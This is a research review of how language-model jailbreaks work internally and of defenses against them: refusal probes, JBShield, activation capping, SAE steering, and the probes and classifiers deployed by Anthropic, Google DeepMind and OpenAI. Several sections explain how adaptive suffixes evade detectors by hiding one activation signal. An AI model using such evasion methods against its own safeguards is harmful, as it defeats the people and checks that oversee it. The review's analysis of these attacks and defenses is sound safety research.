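Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looked for a similar failure in reasoning models. They trained a linear probe on the final token before the answer, using refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, then applied it to every token of the prompt and reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose and stayed high while the model reasoned, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which form the template that closes the reasoning. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

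The researchers interpret the probe's high scores as evidence of an intention to refuse that something later suppresses. But all their harmful examples were refusals and all their harmless examples were answers, so the probe may have learned to detect harm rather than an intention to refuse.

To find the cause of the drop, Yin and colleagues applied the probe separately to each attention head's output at the closing template. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the score strongly toward compliance. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced attack success to below 10%. The intervention can therefore restore refusal, but Yin and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen heads and no test of whether the altered models refuse harmless requests.

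They then used the drop to choose training examples. Each candidate receives the score

drop = highest refusal score during reasoning − refusal score just before the answer

An example that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7 and ranks above one that falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The idea is that a model that already recognises harm needs only a few examples to learn to act on that recognition, and that it should learn most from the examples with the largest drop.

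Yin and colleagues selected 700 examples from a set of 40,000 and fine-tuned two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows attack success rates in percent. JailbreakBench contains direct harmful requests, and WildJailbreak adds disguised ones.

| Training examples | Llama 8B: JailbreakBench | Llama 8B: WildJailbreak | Qwen 7B: JailbreakBench | Qwen 7B: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
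| None | 32.0 | 19.0 | 31.2 | 38.0 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety model | 4.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 700 chosen by the drop | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the 700 examples gave most of the benefit with under 2% of the data, although the full set gave better protection on every test. There was no comparison with 700 examples chosen at random, so the result may show only that a small amount of safety training provides much of the protection.

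Another study, *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), makes that explanation plausible. It tested STAR-1, which fine-tunes on about 1,000 examples without using the drop to choose them. On the same two distilled models, STAR-1 reduced the success of direct harmful requests to 0.3% or less. It also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 5.2% to 25.2% on the Llama model and from 13.2% to 41.6% on the Qwen model. Yin and colleagues' method might also increase refusals of harmless prompts, which they did not measure. They tested only fixed prompts, not attacks adapted to their defense.

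### Where the refusal signal is lost

Yang and colleagues also place the failure at a different point, the first token the model generates. They compared the distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using refusal vectors taken from the chat models. On harmful requests, the two kinds of model had fairly close refusal signals while reading the prompt, but the reasoning model's signal fell at that first token. Forcing the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" lowered attack success from 37.4% to 4.5% on the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the Qwen model.

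Their defense, SafeToken, trains a single embedding placed at the start of the reasoning and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It reduced the success rate of direct requests on the Llama model to 2.2%. An embedding trained on the same data but placed before the user's prompt left the rate at 41.9%, so the position mattered. This is a better control than the one for the 700 examples, though a token just before the reasoning might have more influence for other reasons. GCG still succeeded against SafeToken 25.3% of the time, down from 62.0%.

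Both accounts could describe real changes, since they use different probes and only *First Token Matters* measures the signal relative to a chat model. Evidence from other models suggests that the start matters more. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on the first reasoning token of four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The probes predicted eventual refusal with 76 to 88% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Once the first fifth of the reasoning was fixed, different continuations seldom changed the outcome.

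If the same is true of the distilled models, a drop at the end of the reasoning may mostly reflect a decision the model made much earlier. Ri and colleagues did not test those models, and two of the four they did test came from families in which Yin and colleagues had seen little or no drop. Ri and colleagues also found that existing safety training for reasoning models mainly made the models refuse more often, including on harmless requests, without making their reasoning more likely to change the decision.

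## Detecting and countering jailbreaks while the model runs

A developer can also use an internal analysis without retraining the model. Software reads the activations while the model processes a prompt, then flags the prompt or changes the activations. Hijacking suppression, for example, weakens the strongest contributions from the user's text to the template tokens. These methods run on every prompt, and most prompts are harmless, so a detector's false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts it flags) matters as much as the share of attacks it catches. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags about 50 harmless prompts for every attack.

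### Two concepts in JBShield

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses two directions in the activations at a prompt's last token. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtracted one activation from the other, and took the direction that accounts for most of the differences, which they call the toxic concept. They repeated this with jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts to get a jailbreak concept for each type of attack. To interpret these directions, they listed the words that each one makes more likely. In Mistral 7B, these words include "caution" and "warning" for the toxic concept. For the jailbreak concepts, they include "sure" and "yes" for PAIR, "persona" for AutoDAN, and "decode" for requests encoded in Base64.

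Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises the harm in a jailbreak, but that the jailbreak concept overrides this recognition. The word lists support their conclusion better for the GCG attack, whose prompts produce almost the same warning words as plain harmful requests, than for Puzzler, which only hints at its request and produces mostly meaningless fragments. The toxic concept is also built much like the refusal direction, so it may partly measure whether the model is about to refuse.

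The detector computes two similarities:

toxic score = cos(x − mean of harmless prompts, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(x′ − mean of harmful prompts, jailbreak direction)

Here x and x′ are the new prompt's activations at the layers where the relevant groups differ most. The detector flags the prompt as a jailbreak only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should exceed only the toxic threshold, and the model can refuse it without intervention. When the detector finds a jailbreak, a mitigation step adds the toxic direction to the activations and subtracts the jailbreak direction.

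Calibration needs only 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful ones and 30 examples of the attack. Across nine attacks on five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the detector's average accuracy was 0.95. Mitigation lowered the average attack success rate from 61% to about 2% and changed MMLU scores by less than 2%.

Zhang and colleagues report false positives only through the F1 score, which combines the share of jailbreaks caught, r, with the false-positive rate, f. With equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts,

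F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

The reported "accuracy" appears to be recall, the share of attacks flagged, because one baseline that flagged almost nothing scored 0.00. It would have scored about 0.50 if the harmless half of the test had counted. The false-positive rate implied by recall and F1 is 10% or less for most combinations of attack and model. DrAttack, which breaks a request into pieces, is an exception on Mistral 7B, where a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.80 imply a false-positive rate of about 23%.

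Those harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues put harmless requests inside 850 of AutoDAN's role-play prompts. The detector wrongly flagged 81% of these prompts on both Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, but 3 to 9% on the other three models. On Mistral and Vicuna, the role-play text alone was usually enough to activate the toxic concept.

When calibrated on one attack, the detector often worked on others, and its accuracy on Mistral 7B was usually above 0.84. The main exception was Puzzler, where accuracy was about 0.75 and F1 fell below 0.2, which the researchers attribute to more false positives.

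### How optimized suffixes got past it

Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade JBShield, and none succeeded on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that the original paper doesn't describe these attacks in detail, so they built their own for the same model. JBShield requires both concepts to be active, so an attacker has to hide only one. Derya and Sunar searched for suffixes that weakened refusal and kept the toxic score below its threshold. The jailbreak score stayed high on every suffix, but a high jailbreak score alone doesn't trigger JBShield.

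With JBShield's standard calibration, 53.4% of the suffixes in the strongest setting obtained a harmful answer without being flagged, and 30.7% still worked against the mitigation step. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind did not solve the problem.

These percentages exclude requests for which the search found no suffix, so the 53.4% corresponds to 47 of the original 100 requests. A search that lowered only the toxic score, without trying to weaken refusal, also succeeded on 47. Lowering the toxic score therefore seems to have weakened refusal by itself, as one would expect if JBShield's toxic direction overlaps with the refusal direction.

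### Readings across several layers

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 for each of the last five tokens, giving 15 readings per prompt. On the suffixes that beat JBShield, the readings fell between those typical of harmless and harmful prompts at layer 18, then moved back toward the harmful ones by layer 32. Readings for ordinary harmless and harmful prompts were more consistent.

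If f is the list of readings, μ the average list for harmless prompts, and Σ a matrix describing how the readings vary together, the detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance

d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

This distance measures each deviation relative to the normal variation. With one reading that normally varies by 0.1, a prompt 0.3 away from the average would have a distance of 3. With several readings, an unusual combination also increases the distance. The detector also measures each prompt's distance from plain harmful prompts and flags only prompts that are far from both groups, without needing any examples of jailbreaks.

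It caught all 164 suffix prompts designed to beat JBShield at a 5% false-positive rate, and 81.1% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. The test included only 200 ordinary prompts, so the 1% false-positive rate depends on about two of them.

The detector also worked on many attacks that were not used to design it. At the 5% setting, it caught every prompt from five of the nine attacks in the original JBShield tests, including requests in Zulu and in Base64. It caught 88% of GCG prompts, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts, compared with 98%, 97% and 77% for JBShield, which had used examples of each attack. Derya and Sunar attribute the weak PAIR result to its fluent prompts, which produce activations close to those of harmless ones. The detector may have caught all the Zulu and Base64 prompts because of their language or encoding rather than their harmful content. All the harmless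 test prompts were ordinary instructions from one dataset, so the detector might also flag a harmless question in Zulu.

Derya and Sunar then attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this resistance to a conflict between the attack's two goals, weakening refusal and matching the readings of a harmless prompt. But a model normally answers harmless prompts, so weakening refusal should move a harmful prompt closer to harmless ones, as it did at layer 18. A better explanation seems to be that matching 15 related readings at once is difficult. They tested only one model and only adaptive suffixes, so the 7% is weak evidence of how an adaptive version of PAIR would perform. PAIR evades the detector much more often even without adapting to it.

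### Removing a circuit for one token

*JBShield* and its replacement use directions without examining which components produce them. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) instead searched for the connections that a jailbreak needs. They represented Llama 2 7B as a graph of about 1.6 million connections between attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream. They then used an algorithm to learn, from 100 prompts with successful adversarial suffixes, which connections could reproduce the compliant start of the answer when the rest were set to zero. The resulting circuit had 5% of the connections, or about 80,000.

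The researchers then removed the circuit while the model chose its first token and restored it for the rest of the answer. (With the circuit removed throughout, the model wrote nonsense.) The altered model avoided opening with "Sure" and often began a refusal, which the restored model continued. The model refused 80% of the jailbreak prompts on a general set of harmful requests and 48% on a set about hacking and theft.

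As a control, Mehrbod and colleagues replaced the first token with a random one, and the model refused 30% and 28% of the prompts in the two sets. Disrupting the compliant opening therefore accounts for part of the effect, as expected from the work on shallow alignment. Removing the circuit's connections produced refusal rates 50 percentage points higher than the control on the general set and 20 points higher on the other. A stronger control would have removed the same number of other connections, since any large cut might disrupt the opening similarly.

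Mehrbod and colleagues present the method as a way to detect jailbreaks, but they did not test it on harmless requests, so its false-positive rate is unknown. This omission is serious because the altered model almost always produced the same repetitive opening. If that opening leads to a refusal whatever the user asks, the method can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary question. Both test sets also used the same kind of suffix, so the results don't show how the circuit would perform on other kinds of attack.

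### Strengthening a refusal feature

An intervention can also strengthen refusal directly. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after the sixth layer and found fewer than 100 features active during one refusal. They then held candidate features at a high value on 250 test prompts and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently.

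The table compares the results of holding this feature at 10 or 12 on every prompt with those of a system prompt that asked the model to consider safety. The first two columns of results come from WildGuard, a set that includes disguised requests. The multi-turn attack leads the model toward a harmful answer over several messages. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Multi-turn attack success | MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) |
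|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The higher setting made the model refuse nearly all harmful requests but also most harmless ones, and its general ability collapsed. The system prompt gave slightly better protection against the multi-turn attack with almost no loss of general ability.

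The steered model scored lower because it made more mistakes, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on these tests. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the model chose answer C far more often than the others. When they strengthened a feature for Western philosophy, general ability fell even further in some settings. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a constant high value, not from a special trade-off between safety and ability. Strengthening a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered that model's scores.

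How researchers choose and apply the features may matter. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, which selects features by comparing harmful requests with jailbroken versions, reaches a more favorable conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues themselves suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious, since safe prompts don't need it.

### Limiting drift from the Assistant

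Another way to limit the damage is to change activations only when they leave a normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, do this to counter jailbreaks that give the model a persona. They had three models, of 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. They averaged the activations over the answers in each role and defined

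Assistant Axis = mean for the default assistant − mean over the roles

A model's position along this axis measures how closely it resembles its usual assistant character. The axis also matches the main way the roles differ. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human identity or a new name. Steering toward it made persona jailbreaks less successful, usually because the models redirected their answers to something harmless rather than refusing.

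Distance from the assistant is only a rough guide to harm. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave the models a role in one message and made a harmful request in the next. The further the first answer had drifted from the assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon role was more harmful. Models also drifted in conversations with no attack, especially when users discussed emotional problems or asked the models about their own nature.

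The defense, activation capping, sets a minimum position τ on the axis. If v is the axis scaled to length one, it replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

With τ = 3, an activation at position 5 stays as it is. At position 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the activation to 3. The formula changes nothing at right angles to the axis. The researchers apply the cap at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

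Capping reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This compares well with O'Brien and colleagues' results, though the models and attacks differ. The defense is still only partial, because the jailbreaks originally succeeded 65.3 to 88.5% of the time across the study's three models, and a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35%.

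The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these jailbreaks and ability tests, so the reported balance may look better than it would on new data. They set τ near the average position of ordinary assistant answers, so the cap probably alters many harmless answers slightly. The ability tests suggest these changes do little damage, but they don't measure whether the model becomes worse at legitimate role-play. Lu and colleagues also tried capping in individual conversations that drifted without a jailbreak. In one, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated, emotionally distressed user, and capping mitigated this. They tested only persona-based jailbreaks, however, and a suffix or a prefilled answer might not move the model away from its assistant character.

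### Safety features that a jailbreak holds down

Most feature-based methods start with active features, but the Haiku study showed that a jailbreak may work because an important feature stays inactive. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) distinguish two reasons for this. The prompt may contain nothing that would activate the feature, or other active features may inhibit it. They call the feature suppressed only in the second case.

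They measured this in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using transcoders that break up each layer's MLP separately. The search first selects 50 features per model that are more active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless ones. It then switches each one off and checks whether refusals turn into harmful answers. The final score is

score = z(drive) × z(suppression) × criticality

Drive measures how strongly the residual stream pushes the feature to activate, and suppression measures how strongly other features push against it. The function z expresses each as the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Criticality is the share of tested refusals that disappear when the feature is switched off.

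A feature that is weakly driven and weakly suppressed can get a high score, although Swain and Dutta say that the score is high only when all three parts are high. If drive and suppression are both two standard deviations below average, they multiply to 4, just as they would if both were two above.

The experiments provide better evidence than the formula. The researchers used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until they succeeded. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring feature's activation fell from 51.7 to 20.9, while the suppression acting on it more than tripled. Six of the ten features they tracked in that model showed both changes. Some drop in activation was likely because the researchers started from the prompts on which each feature was most active, but the rise in suppression is harder to explain that way.

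They then left the prompt unchanged and amplified the features that suppress a safety feature. Amplifying them eightfold reduced the safety feature's activation by 42% on average and made the model comply with 29% of the requests it had refused. Amplifying random features from the same layers reduced the activation by 6% and changed 5% of refusals. Suppression can therefore cause some refusals to fail, at least when it is artificially strong.

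The opposite intervention would be the useful one for a defense, but reducing the suppression, or returning a single safety feature to its earlier level, seldom restored refusal. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features. Their method finds parts of the model that a jailbreak affects, but it doesn't yet provide a way to stop the jailbreak.

They also used drive, suppression and criticality as inputs to a linear probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They report an AUROC of 0.719 on Qwen3-8B, meaning that a random harmful prompt had a 71.9% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. A probe on the raw feature activations reached 0.421 and the refusal direction 0.453, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Such weak baselines make the improvement hard to interpret, especially since other researchers have had far better results with simple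 probes.

### Plain probes on unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a direct comparison to test whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. They expected a probe that used only a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns and so generalise better than one that used the whole activation.

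They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts for Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including two jailbreak templates that were not in the training data. They labelled a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The test also included prompts that paired harmful-looking text with a harmless task, such as repeating the text in capitals, so a probe could not succeed just by spotting dangerous words.

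A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single autoencoder feature did not fit even the training data well. Probes with around 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

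Part of the problem is that an autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the originals, its AUROC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, or that the autoencoders may have learned the relevant features badly. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right.

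The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. One feature responded to question marks and separated the two groups well, because only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting such differences probably improved the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also reveal accidental patterns and poor-quality data. They add in an informal summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat the baselines even in difficult conditions, where they had hoped for an advantage.

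It may therefore be possible to train a good detector on labelled activations without understanding the circuit that produced them. Researchers label prompts as harmful or harmless, run them through the model, and use the resulting activations to find a direction that helps distinguish the two groups.

The linear probe's success fits the earlier evidence that many jailbreaks leave the model's representation of harm intact. It also helps explain why Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred badly. Their task was to predict whether an attack would succeed, whereas Smith and colleagues' probe only had to detect what the user wanted, which can stay the same across very different attacks.

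Smith and colleagues report an AUROC near 1 but no false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. The AUROC shows only that a good threshold exists for the test data, and a threshold chosen on familiar prompts could still flag too many unfamiliar ones. The test also included only two new attack templates, neither of which was optimized against the probe. Derya and Sunar cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers evaded detectors by optimizing the model's activations to look harmless while the model still gave a harmful answer. That attack changed the input vectors directly, which a user who can only type text cannot do.

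## What deployed safeguards are built on

AI companies already use probes on some commercial models, along with refusal training and separate text classifiers. In their papers and system cards, they report how well these safeguards work and, in less detail, where the ideas came from.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that check another model's prompts and answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) generated the training data from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model with no harmlessness training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, applied known jailbreak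 techniques to them, and had a language model invent more attacks from descriptions of existing ones.

One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. The answer classifier must stop a harmful answer before the user has seen much of it, so after every token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its loss is

L = λL_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) grows as the estimate moves away from y. L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. Over the course of training, pₜ gradually changes from the current estimate to the highest one so far. Estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 then count as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, because a single high estimate ends the answer when the safeguard is in use.

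Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for everyday use.

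The researchers used a sample of the testers' prompts to compare the layers of protection. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the prompt classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both lowered it to 0.5%. Safety training therefore did little against these prompts, which the testers had written with the classifiers in place.

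A later version with smaller classifiers was more practical. It cut the success rate of unfamiliar jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to less than 5%, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 0.38-point increase applies only to the chemical-weapons rules. With the broader rules from the prototype test, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The jailbreak success rates come from automated tests, since the human testers did not target this version.

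The design uses written rules and attack data. The classifiers take only text as input and learn about jailbreaks only from examples. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of varying the examples generally improved robustness. None of these changes requires knowing what a jailbreak does inside the model.

### Probes as a cheaper first check

The 2026 system replaced the two classifiers with a single one for both the prompt and the answer, and then added a probe. Cunningham and colleagues compared four stages of this development. In the table, a vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

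| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Combined classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The clearest gain is in compute. The final system uses about 40 times less than the combined classifier and 29 times less than the original pair. Anthropic measured its refusal rate over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment (a trial alongside the live service).

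The gain in robustness is less certain, because the final rate is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but a bounty program can miss attacks. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though only with substantial effort.

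The probe reads activations from every layer of the guarded model and gives each token a score, w · x + b. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token doesn't raise an alarm, and then weights each position t in the loss by

weight of t = exp(sₜ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

where sₜ is the averaged score. Suppose a harmful exchange scores −2 at one position in its innocent opening and 3 at another where the harm appears. With only these two positions, the weights would be about 0.007 and 0.993. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, even though the label "harmful" applies to the whole exchange.

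On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations it uses. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and blocking depends on a weighted average of their scores.

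The combined classifier came from attack testing, and the probe came from general work on linear probes. Cunningham and colleagues cite representation rerouting and latent adversarial training only as related work. They suggest that the probe detects signals the text classifiers miss, but they did not investigate what those signals are.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the experiments that informed them, which used prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main problem was length. A simple linear probe scores every token and takes the average:

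score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

A probe that averages scores over a 10,000-token prompt misses an attack if 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and the rest score −1, because the average is −0.94. Taking the highest score instead would catch the attack, but a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high score, and a probe of this kind wrongly flagged 44.0% of them. The compromise chosen was to compute weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and take the highest.

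The table compares this probe with the simple one and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
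| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The simple probe's results are disappointing compared with the near-perfect ones that Smith and colleagues reported at the same company. But Kramár and colleagues had to choose a threshold on different data, in a domain where harmful and legitimate requests look much alike. Even the selected probe missed more than 40% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

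The probe costs less than 1/10,000 as much to run as competing language models. When it passed its least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide. These results don't show how well later models such as Gemini 4 resist jailbreaks.

The basis here is also a general method for reading activations, which the researchers credit to earlier work on probes. They improved it by measuring its errors on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. They also tested about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its measured performance. One design performed about as well as the researchers' own, and the search also produced the method of taking the highest score, which had not been supplied to it. An automated search can therefore produce a competitive probe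 without a theory of jailbreaks.

### Training models to reason about the rules

OpenAI's published work has focused more on the model's own refusals. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues taught reasoning models the text of the company's safety rules. A model given the relevant rules wrote reasoning and answers that applied them. The researchers then trained on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model had to recall them. In a later reinforcement learning stage, a judge model given the rules scored the answers.

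Deliberative alignment came from a non-mechanistic diagnosis of why safety training fails. Guan and colleagues argued that earlier models had to answer immediately and infer the rules from labelled examples. Later results from Ri and colleagues raise doubts about how much the reasoning contributes, although they may not hold for OpenAI's largest models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior to the base model and uses this attribution to improve safety while the model runs. This is closer to an explanation of the failures, but it came after the training method.

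OpenAI protects its recent models with trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that detect cyber abuse from the model's activations, and used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks that its safeguards should cover. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the answers the models did give may have been harmless, and the figures may not apply to GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

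OpenAI attributes the improvement to "new robustness safety training techniques" in its safety overview and uses the same words in the GPT-6 Astra system card. That phrase could describe more reasoning about rules, adversarial training on prompts, or a method based on a study of the model's internals. The basis of the activation classifiers is clearer, since they use the general method of probing.

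### Safeguards on the current Claude models

Anthropic sells its most capable model to vetted organizations as Claude Mythos and, with stricter safeguards, for general use as Claude Fable. It describes Fable 5's cyber safeguards as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous uses. It later added a classifier in response to a jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but that rate doesn't show whether anyone had explained the technique mechanistically.

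Safeguards have sometimes caused many more refusals than the 0.05% measured on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. The company expected many false positives but judged the possible harm from misuse too great. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it reduced the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026. The average refusal rate across all traffic can therefore be low even when people in one profession are refused often.

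Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The model's cyber classifiers cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic deliberately kept a wide safety margin that still blocks some harmless uses. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic therefore seems to rely heavily on the safeguards around the model for the most dangerous subjects, and not only on its trained refusals.

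The system card also includes interpretability work, but Anthropic puts these "white-box" analyses of the model's internals under the reliability of its alignment tests and discusses the robustness of its cyber safeguards in another chapter. The contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, show that the card for version 5.2 keeps the white-box analyses in the alignment chapter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong and presents them as the reason the company can offer the model to everyone.

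### How much the public record can show

None of these accounts attributes a deployed safeguard to an explanation of how a particular jailbreak works inside a model. This is weak evidence that no such analysis played a part. Companies have good reasons to withhold details of their defenses, and Sharma and colleagues say they left some out to keep their system secure. An explanation of why an attack succeeds could be especially useful to attackers. Researchers may also absorb ideas from colleagues without citing a paper, as may have happened with the Haiku study and Anthropic's probes.

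Most published mechanistic studies used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot read the activations of Claude, GPT or Gemini. The companies that develop these models can, and may have done similar studies on their largest models without publishing them.

The evidence is stronger where researchers explain a specific design choice. Cunningham and colleagues had their probe read every layer because versions that read fewer layers let more attacks through. They made this choice by comparing error rates, though a study of jailbreak circuits might have identified the layers that matter.
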